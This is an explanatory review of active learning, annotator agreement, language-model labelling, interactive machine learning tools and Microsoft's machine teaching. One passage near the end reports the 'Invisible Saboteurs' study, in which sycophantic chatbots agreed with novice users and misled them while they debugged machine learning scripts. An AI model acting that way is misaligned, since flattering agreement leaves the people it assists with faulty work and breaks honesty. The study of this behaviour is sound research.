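Even experts disagree about which ads are clickbait, so Krause and Chang did not treat any label as the truth. They measured agreement between two sets of labels with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of ads on which two labellers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned labels at their usual rates without looking at the ads. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, chance agreement gives 0, and systematic disagreement gives a negative number.

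Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which matters when a category is rare. Suppose two people each mark 5% of ads as clickbait. By chance, they would agree on 90.5% of the ads ($0.05^2 + 0.95^2$), so if they actually agree on 95%, kappa is only 0.47. If they each mark 40% of ads as clickbait, chance agreement is 52%, and agreeing on 95% gives a kappa of 0.90. A model that labeled every ad benign would match either person's labels on 95% of the ads in the first example, but its kappa would be 0. According to Krause and Chang, researchers widely regard values above 0.8 as exceptionally good and generally accept values above 0.4.

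The experiment tested two versions of Google's Gemini Nano model, with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts), on an easier and a harder task. For comparison, Krause and Chang fine-tuned the same models on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. The table gives each model's agreement with the experts.

| Task | Model | Trained on crowd labels | Trained on chosen expert labels | Agreement between experts |
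|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 1.8 billion | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Easier | 3.25 billion | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Harder | 1.8 billion | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Harder | 3.25 billion | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The easier task took six rounds and 400 to 450 training examples, and the harder one took five rounds and about 250. The larger model's kappa rose by 55% to 65% with 1/400 to 1/200 of the labels. The smaller model's kappa barely rose, although it matched its crowd-trained version with far fewer labels. All the models remained well short of the experts. The factor of 10,000 in the title refers to larger models in production, for which Krause and Chang give no scores.

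### Four changes at once

The experiment cannot show how much of this came from choosing the ads well, because the two training sets also differed in size, labellers and amount of clickbait.

The labellers alone could explain a good deal. The crowd's agreement with the experts was 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one, so a model trained on the crowd's labels learned a different idea of clickbait from the one that the experts tested it on. Krause and Chang report that label quality has to exceed a kappa of 0.8 to beat crowd labels reliably. (Their experts fell just short of this on the harder task, and the larger model improved anyway.)

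About 5% of the crowd's labels were positive, compared with about 40% of the experts'. If a model that flagged 5% of ads were tested on a set in which 40% were clickbait, its kappa would be only 0.15 even if every flag were correct. Most of the crowd-trained models scored higher than this, so they must have flagged more ads, but the difference in positive rates may still have lowered their scores.

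The difference in size is also smaller than it looks. The crowd's set held about 5,000 positive labels and the experts' set for the easier task held 160 to 180, a ratio of about 30 to 1. Two people worked on each of the experts' examples. Krause and Chang do not report how a model does with, say, 5,000 crowd labels, so much of the crowd's set may have been unnecessary.

The test ads came from the same boundary pairs as the experts' training ads. This favours a model trained on such pairs, and the results are weak evidence of how either model would handle ordinary ads.

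A fair control would give the same experts an equal number of random ads, fine-tune the same models on those labels and test all the models on ads drawn separately. But 400 random ads would contain at most about four cases of clickbait, so models trained on the chosen ads would probably do better just because they had more clickbait to learn from. A stricter control would draw randomly from the ads the first model had labeled clickbait and those it had labeled benign, in proportions that gave the same 40% clickbait. If models trained on the closest pairs still did better, the improvement would be due to the choice of pairs.

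*nnActive* (2025), a benchmark for outlining organs and other structures in three-dimensional medical scans, shows how much the stricter control can matter. Every active learning strategy beat a baseline that picked patches of the scans completely at random, but random patches seldom include a small organ. A baseline that drew more of its patches from the structures of interest often beat the active strategies. Only one strategy, based on entropy, beat this second baseline more often than it lost to it, and only slightly more often.

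Finding enough examples of the rare category may therefore be the most valuable part of Google's method, and the prompted language model does that before any expert labels an ad. *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors* (2026) reports a consistent result on image sets with rare categories, where combining a large pretrained model's provisional labels with active learning beat ordinary active learning by a wide margin. The benefit shrank when a weaker pretrained model supplied the labels.

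### Chosen and random labels under equal conditions

Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) made a fairer comparison, using text, in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*. They hid the known labels in four data sets and revealed each one only when a strategy selected that example. They tested three kinds of model, which chose examples by uncertainty or by disagreement, and averaged each result over ten runs. In 75% of the combinations of model, data set and number of labels, at least one strategy beat random choice. But a developer has to pick a strategy before seeing any results, and individual strategies beat random choice in only 60.9% of cases. The gains were often small. With a fifth of a pool of customer reviews labelled, one neural network classified 74.8% of new reviews correctly after uncertainty sampling and 74.1% after random choice.

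Labelled data is often still used after the model that chose it has been replaced, so Lowell and colleagues also trained a second kind of model on the first one's choices. The second model did better than it would have with randomly chosen examples in only 37.5% of cases. In the worst case, a network trained on reviews picked by a committee of networks of another kind scored 65.2%, nearly nine points below its score with random reviews. Examples near one model's decision boundary may be far from another's, so ads that Google chooses using one model may be of little help in training its successor. The results were better for marking names of people and places in text, where chosen examples almost always beat random ones, even in a different model, though by less than two points.

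Choosing which examples to label can also appear to help because researchers have trained the comparison model badly. Munjal, Hayat and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks*, point to two studies that used the same images and settings but reported results for random choice that differed by 13%. They compared seven strategies with random choice on two standard sets of small photographs, training 25 models for each, and found that none differed significantly from it. With 30% of the simpler set labelled, random choice averaged 80.36% accuracy and the best strategy averaged 80.25%.

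Munjal and colleagues then added regularisation, which makes a network less likely to memorise its training examples. They randomly distorted the images during training and averaged several saved versions of the network's weights. Two earlier studies had reported about 68% accuracy on the simpler set when a randomly chosen 20% of the images were labelled. Munjal and colleagues reached 77% with random choice in their ordinary set-up and 86% with regularisation. Better training improved accuracy far more than better selection did. For ecologists who use active learning, *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) sets repeated random baselines as the minimum standard of evidence, because a single run may be unusually good or bad.

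Some pools contain whole groups of examples that the model cannot learn. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight strategies with five models on questions about pictures, and none reliably beat random choice. The strategies kept picking questions beyond the models' abilities because, as with noisy labels, the models stayed uncertain about them. Some questions required reading, such as what a word on a wall said, and others required outside knowledge, such as what the symbol on a car's bonnet stood for. Density weighting, which Settles recommended for avoiding outliers, would probably not have helped, because these questions have plenty of similar neighbours. When Karamcheti and colleagues removed these questions from the pool, active learning became markedly more efficient.

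### Pretrained models

A model that has already learned from a lot of other data needs fewer labels, however people choose them. Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025), in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, measured this on three image sets, repeating each experiment 20 times. Active learning alone improved on random choice by 1% to 4%. Pretraining and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the labelled images, together improved random choice by up to 60%. Active learning also takes more computation, since reaching 10,000 labels at 500 per round means training the network 20 times.

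When Werner and colleagues added active learning to the best combination of the other methods, margin sampling and a few other strategies still beat random choice by a small but statistically significant amount. Strategies that selected only for variety did not consistently beat it.

Results for language models are more mixed. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, studied a method that trains a model directly on pairs of its own answers, one of them marked as better. A program chose the pairs either at random or by an active rule, which took the prompts on which the model was least certain, then the pairs of answers whose implied rewards were furthest apart. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, the active rule had no consistent advantage, and each round took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that on-policy data, meaning the model's own answers, is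 informative enough for a random sample to work well. The active rule helped one fragile model, which lost much of its general ability in some runs with random pairs. The study tested only one active rule, and all the preferences came from other models instead of people.

*Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) found the opposite for a small language model trained on machine-written examples. Random selection needed 33% to 100% more examples to match the best strategies, and plain uncertainty sampling did best. This may be partly because a written example, like a demonstration, gives a model more information than a preference does.

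In *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025) suggest why published comparisons contradict each other so often. An active learning experiment has many settings, including the data, the model, the batch size, the first few labels and the measure of success, and most researchers vary only one or two of them. Gonsior and colleagues ran about 4.6 million combinations on 92 data sets, which took 3.6 million hours of processor time. They conclude that two studies with different settings agree only by chance. The choice of software package also had a surprising influence, although the packages were supposed to implement the same strategies. They also describe a large benchmark that a second team repeated with very different results, finding that more than half of the strategies had no significant advantage over random choice.

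Across these comparisons, chosen labels seem to help slightly more often than they hurt, and which strategy will help is hard to predict. The largest saving, for language models, is a factor of two. Google reported a saving of at least a factor of 200, so most of that probably came from the experts, the larger share of clickbait and a crowd-labeled set that was larger than necessary.

### What practitioners report

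People who use active learning in their work are more satisfied with it than the benchmarks would suggest. Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, surveyed 144 people who work on language technology, 63 of whom had used active learning. Respondents described 33 projects since 2020 in which people had supplied the labels. They judged 91% successful and found active learning effective in 67%. They said they would use it again in 28 of the 33.

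The two percentages mean that at least eight projects succeeded without active learning seeming effective. Practitioners would find its effectiveness hard to judge anyway, because a team would have to label a second, random set to find out how much labelling it had saved. Lowell and colleagues point out that this would defeat the purpose of active learning. The sample probably leans towards enthusiasts, since the organisers sent personal invitations to 601 people who had published papers on the subject.

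Most of the projects used uncertainty sampling with fairly small language models. Respondents who were disappointed with active learning blamed a lack of suitable tools (24%), the work of setting it up (21%) and poor overall performance (21%). Some (15%) mentioned that the data was tied to the model used to select it, as Lowell and colleagues had found. Among those who had decided against active learning, 49% said they lacked the expertise and only 14% doubted that it worked.

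The survey also suggests that slow strategies are more practical than researchers assume. Gonsior and colleagues cut off any strategy that took more than five minutes per round, assuming that annotators would wait about as long as a coffee break. More than half of the users in the survey said they would accept waiting a day.

### Disagreement that is not error

Google's experts reached a kappa of about 0.8 with each other. If each marked 40% of the ads as clickbait, they disagreed on about 9% of all the ads. Carelessness may explain some of these disagreements, but two careful experts can also read the same rule differently.

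Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, use the term human label variation for plausible differences of this kind that come from ambiguity or differing views. They argue that active learning usually assumes one true label for each example, a labeller who always supplies it and an equal cost for every label. Settles had already questioned the last two assumptions. The first is harder to give up because collecting several labels per example so that errors cancel out makes sense only if the minority labels are wrong.

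An alternative is to record the spread of opinion. If six people out of ten call an ad clickbait, its label becomes 0.6, which researchers call a soft label. Soft labels change which ads are worth labeling. If the model already gives that ad a probability of 0.6, uncertainty sampling would still put it near the top of the list, although the prediction matches people's opinions exactly and another round of labeling would not improve it. Gruber and colleagues cite a proposal by Baumler and colleagues to align the model's uncertainty with the uncertainty among annotators. A program that did this would skip that ad and select one where the model predicted 0.6 but people were likely to be unanimous.

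The program may also have to choose whom to ask. If labellers differ in their views as well as their skill, sending every question to the most reliable person trains the model on only that person's opinions. Asking ten people about each ad shows more of the disagreement, but the same budget then covers only a tenth as many ads.

Separating disagreement from error is difficult. Gruber and colleagues point out that researchers usually reason in a circle, concluding that a task is subjective because people disagree about it, then excusing the disagreement because the task is subjective. Weber-Genzel and colleagues found one way to separate error from disagreement in a task where annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another. The annotators explained their labels, then judged in a second round whether each label was valid given its explanation. This helps identify mistakes, but it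 requires more of the human work that active learning is meant to save.

### Language models as annotators

Google's language model only suggested which ads the experts should see. *Next Generation Active Learning* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to supply the labels. An ordinary query strategy picks the texts, and five language models small enough to run on a single graphics card label each one several times. A separate program then combines their answers, using each model's confidence and how often it repeats the same answer. The program learns from 50 texts with known labels how much to rely on each model.

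Two safeguards limit the damage from wrong labels. If the prediction of the classifier in training differs from the combined label, that label counts half as much. If all five models give a category a very low probability, the classifier learns not to predict it, which is useful even when the right category is uncertain. The combined labels were 95% accurate for film reviews, 89% for news stories, 80% for types of question and 78% for sentences from medical abstracts. Classifiers trained on them came close to those trained on the original labels, and did slightly better for film reviews.

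The method is not entirely free of human annotation, although Qi and colleagues describe it that way. Besides the 50 labelled texts, it used a labelled validation set of between 452 and 29,672 texts to tune the program that combines the answers. All four data sets had also been public for years, so some of the texts may have been in the language models' training data.

Labels that are good enough to train a classifier may still be too unreliable for research. Suppose a political scientist wants to know whether one party talks more about the economy than another, when both actually do so in 30% of their sentences. If a language model misses a tenth of these sentences for one party and a fifth for the other, because the parties use different words, the measured rates will be 27% and 24%. With 10,000 sentences from each party, that difference is highly statistically significant even though the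 parties don't differ, and adding more machine labels would only make the false result look more certain.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labels from language models lead researchers to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. The conclusion was wrong in about 31% of cases with the best models and in half with the smallest. Missing a real effect was more common than finding a false one. The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some models on political ideology, and it was no lower for tasks on which people agreed perfectly. Rewording the prompt made little difference on average, but a dishonest researcher could choose among the models and prompts to produce a false positive for 94.4%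 of the hypotheses with no real effect.

Better models made fewer of these errors, and models have improved a great deal since 2025, so the 31% figure is probably out of date. The problem may persist, though, because the results most likely to be wrong were those near the significance threshold, where even a few bad labels can change the conclusion.

Baumann and colleagues also tested 21 ways of adding human labels, combining different rules for picking the texts that people label with different statistical corrections. One correction, confidence-driven inference, resembles uncertainty sampling. People label mainly the texts on which the language model is least confident, and the researcher adjusts the estimate for the uneven selection. This and a second correction reduced false positives to the intended level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Discarding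 the machine labels often protected best against false positives. With only 100 human labels, the false positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% for uncorrected mixtures of human and machine labels. But such a small sample can miss real effects, and even with 1,000 human labels about 20% of all conclusions were wrong.

*DALL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model a smaller role. The user fills in a form to create labelling rules, for example that certain phrases signal a positive review, and the system applies them to the whole data set. Active learning then selects texts where the rules conflict or the model is unsure. The language model analyses them and suggests corrections to the labels or the rules, and the user decides what to change. In tests, the system was at least as accurate as two established labelling tools and a language model working alone, and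 labelling took much less time. The language model in that comparison was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was about three years old by then.

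## Gesture instruments and human-centred machine learning

Settles's learners and Google's ad classifier selected which examples people should label. Interactive machine learning leaves more of that choice to people, who can also make examples from scratch. Researchers in human-computer interaction developed this approach in tools for designers and musicians who could recognise what they wanted but could not easily program it.

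### Painting a hand

*A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction* (Fails and Olsen, 2003) describes Crayons, a tool for designing programs that respond to a camera. A program that follows a user's hand, for example, has to classify each pixel as skin or background, and adjusting such a classifier manually could take weeks or months. With Crayons, a designer paints part of the hand in one colour and part of the background in another. Crayons then trains a classifier, ideally within three seconds, and tints every pixel according to its predicted class. The designer paints over the mistakes, and Crayons retrains the classifier.

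To train this quickly, Fails and Olsen settled for a cruder learning algorithm. Crayons uses a decision tree, which classifies a pixel by a series of tests, such as whether its red value is above a threshold. Searching for the best threshold on each of about 175 features took too long, so the program considers only the middle fifth of the values. This makes the trees somewhat worse, but the designer can correct them much sooner. Predicting well on new data, the usual aim of supervised learning, also mattered less, because the designer could paint on any new picture where the classifier failed.

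Five people tested Crayons on four tasks, working until 98% of pixels matched a version labelled by hand. Average times ranged from 39 seconds for finding a laser spot to 5 minutes 20 seconds for finding skin. People who painted a little and checked often finished sooner than those who painted a lot before looking. The laser result is weak evidence because a spot of 100 pixels covers about 0.1% of a 77,000-pixel picture, so a classifier that never found the spot would still have reached 98%. The skin result is more convincing, but it was measured on the same pictures that people had painted on.

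Ware and colleagues at the University of Waikato used the term "interactive machine learning" in the title of a working paper in 2000, before Fails and Olsen, who often get the credit for it. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) credits Fails and Olsen more narrowly with introducing the term to human-computer interaction. Users in the Waikato study built classifiers on a two-dimensional display without any learning algorithm, and did well when a few attributes were enough to predict the label. The cycle of training, viewing and correcting comes from Fails and Olsen's system, Crayons.

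### Playing the model

The Wekinator, a program by Rebecca Fiebrink, applies the same cycle to sound. Suppose a composer wants an instrument that responds to a hand moving in front of a webcam. The synthesiser has nine or more settings, which interact and so are hard to control with sliders. The composer finds a sound they like, holds a hand in some position and records the two together as training examples, then repeats this with a few more sounds. A neural network learns to turn hand positions into settings, usually within a few seconds.

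When the composer plays, the trained network should produce roughly the chosen sounds at the recorded positions, and it produces new sounds between them. If a sound is wrong, the composer records the right one at that position, or deletes an example that caused the problem, and retrains the network. The Wekinator can also train classifiers, for instance to recognise different violin bow strokes.

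*Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning* (Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman, 2011) reports three user studies. Seven composers met weekly for ten weeks to use the program and suggest improvements. In a university course, 21 students each built two gesture-controlled systems. A professional cellist trained eight classifiers for a bow whose built-in sensors measured its position, speed, tilt and other properties.

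Users could test a model by playing it or by cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside part of the training examples, trains on the rest and measures accuracy on the part set aside. The composers never used cross-validation. For each task, the students used it once and played the model 4.8 times on average.

### What the musicians listened for

The musicians wanted the right sound or label for each gesture, but errors on gestures that would never occur in the performance did not matter to them. The cellist was also less bothered by mistakes that a human cellist might make.

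The shape of the decision boundary mattered too. As the cellist drew her bow, a classifier was supposed to change its label from "frog", the end she held, to "middle". She did not much mind where the label changed, as long as it changed only once, but some versions flickered between the two. One remedy was to adjust the algorithm. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new gesture the most common label among the $k$ recorded gestures most similar to it. With $k = 1$, a single stray example creates a pocket of wrong labels around it, but raising $k$ to 5 allows the examples around it to outvote it. The other remedy was to record more examples along the boundary, with labels that changed cleanly from one side to the other.

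The composers liked models that surprised them, though engineers would normally count surprising behaviour as a fault. They sometimes added examples just to make the instrument more complex. Some said this made it feel more like an acoustic instrument.

For six of the cellist's classifiers, Fiebrink and colleagues compared her rating of each version with its cross-validation accuracy. The correlation was positive for two classifiers (0.65 and 0.93) and negative for the other four (between −0.44 and −0.74). Some of these figures may rest on only three versions, so they are imprecise, but the explanation for the negative correlations is convincing. In one early training set, every example of one category had the wrong label. Because the mistake was consistent, the model did very well on the held-out examples but was useless on the cello. In other cases the cellist had probably recorded different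 categories on different strings, and the classifier had learned to recognise the string. Cross-validation cannot reveal such faults because the held-out examples share them, but the cellist found them by playing.

Many users changed their goals while working. Twelve of the students chose different gestures after a model failed to learn the first ones or did something unexpected that they found useful. Most of the composers began with no fixed gestures and found them by exploring. The cellist trained a classifier to distinguish three bow speeds, then tried five when that worked.

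The users changed their technique as well. Ten students said they had learned to record clearer examples, such as tilting a sensor all the way instead of halfway. When a classifier kept confusing two of the cellist's bouncing strokes, ricochet and spiccato, she realised that her spiccato was at fault. Correcting it improved both the classifier and her playing.

These studies show what 29 musicians and students cared about. They are weaker evidence that the Wekinator leads to better instruments than other methods do, because they had no comparison group and the composers were rating a tool they had helped to design.

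### A human design process

*Human-Centered Machine Learning* (2016), a workshop proposal by Gillies, Fiebrink and twelve co-authors, built a general argument on such observations. It begins with the hidden human work in machine learning, then describes applied machine learning as co-adaptive, meaning that a person changes the program's behaviour and also changes their own methods and goals in response to what the program can learn. The concept being taught is therefore likely to change during training. The paper concludes that in interactive machine learning "the computer is part of a human design process", whereas active learning puts a person inside an algorithm's process.

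Tools for training models should therefore help users explore, compare and refine alternatives, as designers do. They should also help users work out why a model has failed to learn something, and recognise what it cannot learn from the available data.

The fourteen authors call their approach "human-centred machine learning". The term "machine teaching" appears only in the biography of one of them, Saleema Amershi, who was then a member of Microsoft's Machine Teaching group. Patrice Simard and colleagues set out that group's programme the following year.

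The argument contradicts three assumptions of active learning. The most basic is that the target stays fixed. For example, a learner might search for a cut-off between 0 and 1 by repeatedly halving the interval. The person has 0.3 in mind and truthfully labels the point 0.5 as 1, meaning above the cut-off, so the learner discards the upper half. If the person then decides that 0.6 would be better, the learner can no longer find the cut-off, even though every answer was right when the person gave it.

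Active learning also assumes an oracle that only answers queries, whereas a musician can volunteer examples that no pool contains. Baum and Lang's network generated characters that people could not read, but a musician who invents a gesture knows what it should mean. Uncertainty sampling selects examples near the model's current decision boundary, while musicians provide examples near where the boundary should be.

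The remaining assumption, that accuracy is the only measure of success, fails because two bow classifiers can be equally accurate even though the output of one flickers between classes and the other's does not. Accuracy is also hard to measure here. Musicians often have only their training set to test on, and they deliberately fill it with corrections and borderline cases, so it may not resemble future examples.

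These assumptions are more reasonable for some tasks than others. A company with a written advertising policy has a fairly stable target until the policy changes, but a composer may not know what the instrument should do until it exists.

### Concepts that change during labelling

People change their minds about labels even when the task seems simple. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues call this concept evolution in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (2014). They had nine machine learning experts label the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, the experts gave the same label 81.7% of the time and changed about 37 labels each. Equal carelessness in both sessions would have produced about as many changes in one direction as in the other. For six of the nine experts, significantly more changes went in one direction, which suggests that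 their idea of the category had shifted.

The team's remedy, structured labelling, lets people sort examples into groups within each category and add tags. Someone collecting pages about travel might put pages about luggage in one group and decide later whether they count as travel. Amershi (2016) reported in a keynote talk that people labelled more consistently this way and preferred it to ordinary labelling. Taking the majority of several labels, the usual treatment for noise, would not solve this problem because it could mix a person's old concept with their new one.

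People's standards can also rise while the thing they are judging stays the same. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. They used only pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an overall average of 17.1%. When the same voter judged the same pair again, the share rose by 2.30 points a month. In 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat, so people became harder to please without changing their minds about which model was better.

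Harder questions could produce the same pattern. The rise remained after Chen and colleagues controlled for the language, topic and difficulty of the prompts, but they did not have the text of the prompts and could not completely rule out this explanation.

The evidence of a shared shift is weaker for expert ratings. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate one research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. Agreement between the two ratings was only moderate (0.59, where 1 is perfect). The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which was not statistically significant, so the changes may reflect inconsistency more than drift. Between the rounds, the team tuned a system to the first ratings and had it select new ideas. After correcting for how each researcher's rating of the repeated idea had changed,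 the team found no improvement in the ratings of the selected ideas. But nearly half of these supposedly new ideas had already appeared in the first round, which left little room for improvement.

### More than answering questions

People who know what they want may still dislike answering a learner's questions. Amershi and colleagues describe a study by Cakmak and colleagues in which people taught a robot new concepts by example. The robot learned faster when it chose the questions, but people found the constant questions annoying, and some lost track of what they were teaching. When the robot asked only some of the time, it learned just as fast and people preferred this. Most of all, they liked deciding when the robot could ask. Active learning can therefore be part of a process that the person controls.

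People can also give a program information besides labels. Stumpf and colleagues showed people paper mock-ups of an email classifier that explained its predictions, and asked for any feedback that might correct its mistakes. The roughly 500 suggestions they received included adding features, changing the importance of words and extracting different information from the text. *Do Machine Teachers Dream of Algorithms?* (Ramos, Ng and colleagues, 2019) had a person play the learner, with office materials in place of software, and also found that teachers expressed knowledge beyond labels.

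Richer controls can also create difficulties for users. Kulesza and colleagues built a text classifier that let users ask about its predictions and showed them, for example, that it associated the word "job" more with news than with résumés. Users could then adjust this association. Most made the classifier significantly more accurate, but all had trouble. They had thousands of words to choose from, and changing one could alter predictions for seemingly unrelated messages.

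Amershi and colleagues report that users of CueFlik, a tool for training image classifiers, built better models in the same time when they could undo changes and return to earlier versions. This is one of the cases they chose to illustrate the role of users, so it does not show how often extra control helps.

### Novices as teachers

People without training in machine learning can misunderstand how a model responds to their examples. In *How do People Train a Machine?*, Sanchez, Caramiaux and colleagues (2021) had novices teach a neural network to recognise sketches, one step at a time. The order of the sketches mattered, especially early on. Simple operations on a drawing helped the novices understand the model, but some inherent properties of neural networks confused them.

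Language models let novices describe a category instead of teaching it by example. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) asked 37 people with no programming experience to build filters for unwanted YouTube comments. Participants had 15 minutes with each of three systems: one that used active learning to select comments for labelling, one for writing keyword rules, and one for writing prompts to a language model.

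The prompted filters caught about 20 percentage points more of the unwanted comments than the filters trained on labels, and 23 points more than the rules. Overall accuracy was almost the same for all three, so the prompted filters must also have removed more comments that people wanted to keep. The prompted filters came close to their best performance within five minutes and improved little after that. One participant said they had to change their wording "to match what AI would understand", a small example of the co-adaptation that Gillies and colleagues described.

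Participants found labelling easiest when they sensed what they disliked but could not put it into words. Rules suited specific topics, and prompts suited general, fairly clear preferences. Some participants combined the methods by adding misclassified comments to their prompts as examples.

The study used a version of GPT-4 from late 2023, and newer models would probably follow prompts better. The study also tested filters on 100 comments that participants had labelled before they built any filter, with instructions to apply their criteria consistently. Anyone who changed their mind later would have scored worse for building the filter they now wanted.

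A chatbot can also help a novice train a model, but its advice may mislead. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, a 2025 experiment, novices used chatbots to debug two machine learning scripts, each with four planted errors, such as extreme outliers in the training data. The paper concluded that sycophantic chatbots, which tend to agree with the user, misled the novices. *Designing Accessible and Rigorous ML Experiments* (2026) warns of a similar risk in tools that recommend each step to beginners, who may produce a more plausible experiment without understanding the statistics behind it. It recommends explaining trade-offs and asking users to justify their choice of method.

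### Measuring feel

Failure is hard to define when users can change the goal whenever they like and judge the result by feel. A student who cannot build the intended instrument may settle for another and be delighted with it. Gillies and colleagues acknowledge that user studies are not easy to connect with the quantitative methods of machine learning. Amershi and colleagues note that when an interactive system fails, the fault may lie in the interface, the algorithm or their combination.

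Some studies do not measure the model's performance. *TofuML* (2025), for example, had novices train sound classifiers with a physical device and asked how engaging they found it, but did not measure how well the classifiers worked. Such a study can show that people enjoy training a model, but not that they can do it well.

Fiebrink and colleagues reply that accuracy alone can be just as misleading, as it was for the cellist's mislabelled examples. They recommend keeping objective measures, because their users also needed models that worked on new gestures, but testing by hand as well. Where possible, they would also build criteria such as a smooth boundary into the algorithm. They add that people who train a model for themselves may know best how to test it, because they know how they will use it. This argument is weaker when the errors affect other people. Someone whose comment a filter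 wrongly removes cannot avoid the filter in the way that a musician can avoid a gesture the model gets wrong.

A human goal can also have an objective measure other than accuracy. Fiebrink and Gillies, in their introduction to a 2018 journal issue on human-centred machine learning, describe a tool by Kim and Pardo for marking every occurrence of a sound in a recording. The tool presents the passages most likely to contain the sound, whereas uncertainty sampling would present those with the least certain classification in order to improve the classifier. Kim and Pardo chose the likely passages because the user wants a finished set of marks and has no further use for the classifier. The measure of success was the user's time, which fell by half compared with marking by hand.

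Researchers can also measure changes in people's standards by having them judge something that has stayed the same. Chen and colleagues used pairs that did not include a given model to estimate how much harsher voters became each month, then subtracted this from the model's results. This reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month. A composer could do something similar by keeping an early version of an instrument and rating it again a few weeks later.

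## Machine teaching at Microsoft and the theory of the best examples

The musicians who trained the Wekinator chose their own examples and found out by trial and error which ones worked. Two groups of researchers have studied how a teacher should choose examples, and both call their subject machine teaching. At Microsoft, Patrice Simard's group built tools for people who know a subject but not how algorithms learn. Xiaojin Zhu, a computer scientist, studies how to find the best training set for leading a given learning algorithm to a chosen model, a mathematical problem that need not involve a human teacher. According to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *‘Machine teaching’ is a thing, and Microsoft wants to own it*, Zhu has used the term since 2013, and he and Microsoft agree that their definitions overlap.

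### A shortage of teachers

In *Machine Teaching*, Simard, Amershi and colleagues (2017) argue that demand for machine learning models far exceeds the supply of people who can build them. They estimate that the world had tens of thousands of machine learning experts but tens of millions of domain experts, people who understand the problem, such as a paralegal with thousands of briefs to sort. They want domain experts to be able to build models without help.

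Product teams usually worked differently. The owner of the problem wrote guidelines, paid outside workers to label perhaps 50,000 examples, and sometimes discovered afterwards that the guidelines were wrong. A machine learning expert picked an algorithm, and engineers adjusted the features, which are the measurable properties a model uses, such as how often a word appears on a page. One round typically took weeks. When the model broke months later, the people who understood it might have left. At an internal Microsoft conference in 2016, an audience member said that her biggest nightmare was a good model that nobody could reproduce, and that she had seen this "hundreds of times" at Bing, the company's search engine.

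Simply asking domain experts for more labels would not help much. Pinhanez (2019) writes in *Machine Teaching by Domain Experts* that experts seem to immensely dislike serving as oracles, a common problem for developers of medical systems.

Most of Simard's remedies come from software engineering. Programmers write in a high-level language, and a compiler translates their code for a particular machine. Simard and colleagues treat the learning algorithm as the compiler. The teacher supplies knowledge through an interface that stays the same when engineers change the algorithm, although the new algorithm may need more teaching. The resulting models are somewhat less accurate than they would be if an expert tuned the algorithm for each task.

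Programmers also break large problems into small ones. Simard and colleagues asked dozens of software engineers whether they could write the game Tetris. All said yes, and some wondered why it would take more than two days. When they asked a handful of machine learning experts whether they could teach a computer to recognise kitchen utensils, most were unsure. Simard and colleagues attribute the difference to the engineers' skill at decomposition. But Tetris has complete rules that anyone can write down, while people recognise a ladle without knowing how they do it. Simard and colleagues accept that people label things this way, and add that a teacher who knew the rule could simply program it. They argue, however, that people can often name simpler concepts that make a judgement easier, even if they cannot state the whole rule.

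These simpler concepts can become features. Suppose that a label depends on two yes-or-no features, $A$ and $B$, and should be "yes" when exactly one of them is present. Logistic regression cannot learn this from $A$ and $B$ alone, because no weights give a high total for one feature and a low total for both or neither. If the teacher adds a third feature, $A \wedge B$, which is 1 when both are present, then

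$$A + B - 2(A \wedge B)$$

equals 1 when exactly one feature is present and 0 otherwise. The model can learn the third feature from examples too, since it is a simple concept in its own right.

Features also keep a model from learning coincidences in a small training set. *Machine teaching*, an article on Microsoft's website, gives the example of an algorithm that has seen only a few cars labelled good or bad. It might infer that good cars have a 2 as the fourth number on their licence plates, whereas a person would point it to safety ratings and fuel consumption. Simard and colleagues go further and say that features a teacher picks this way are immune to overfitting, because the teacher's knowledge of the subject does not depend on the training set.

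The teacher is also responsible for finding the model's errors by searching a large pool of unlabelled examples. Someone building a classifier for recipe pages might search for "source of proteins" and discover recipes for insects. Simard and colleagues think uncertainty sampling would be of little use here. A model that has never seen an insect recipe may give such a page a probability far below 0.5 of being a recipe, so uncertainty sampling would be unlikely to select it.

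Finally, the system should keep every label, feature and decision under version control, which programmers use to record and undo changes. Teachers who change their minds can also move a whole part of a concept at once, for example by taking botanical gardens out of "gardening" without relabelling any pages.

### Recipe pages in PICL

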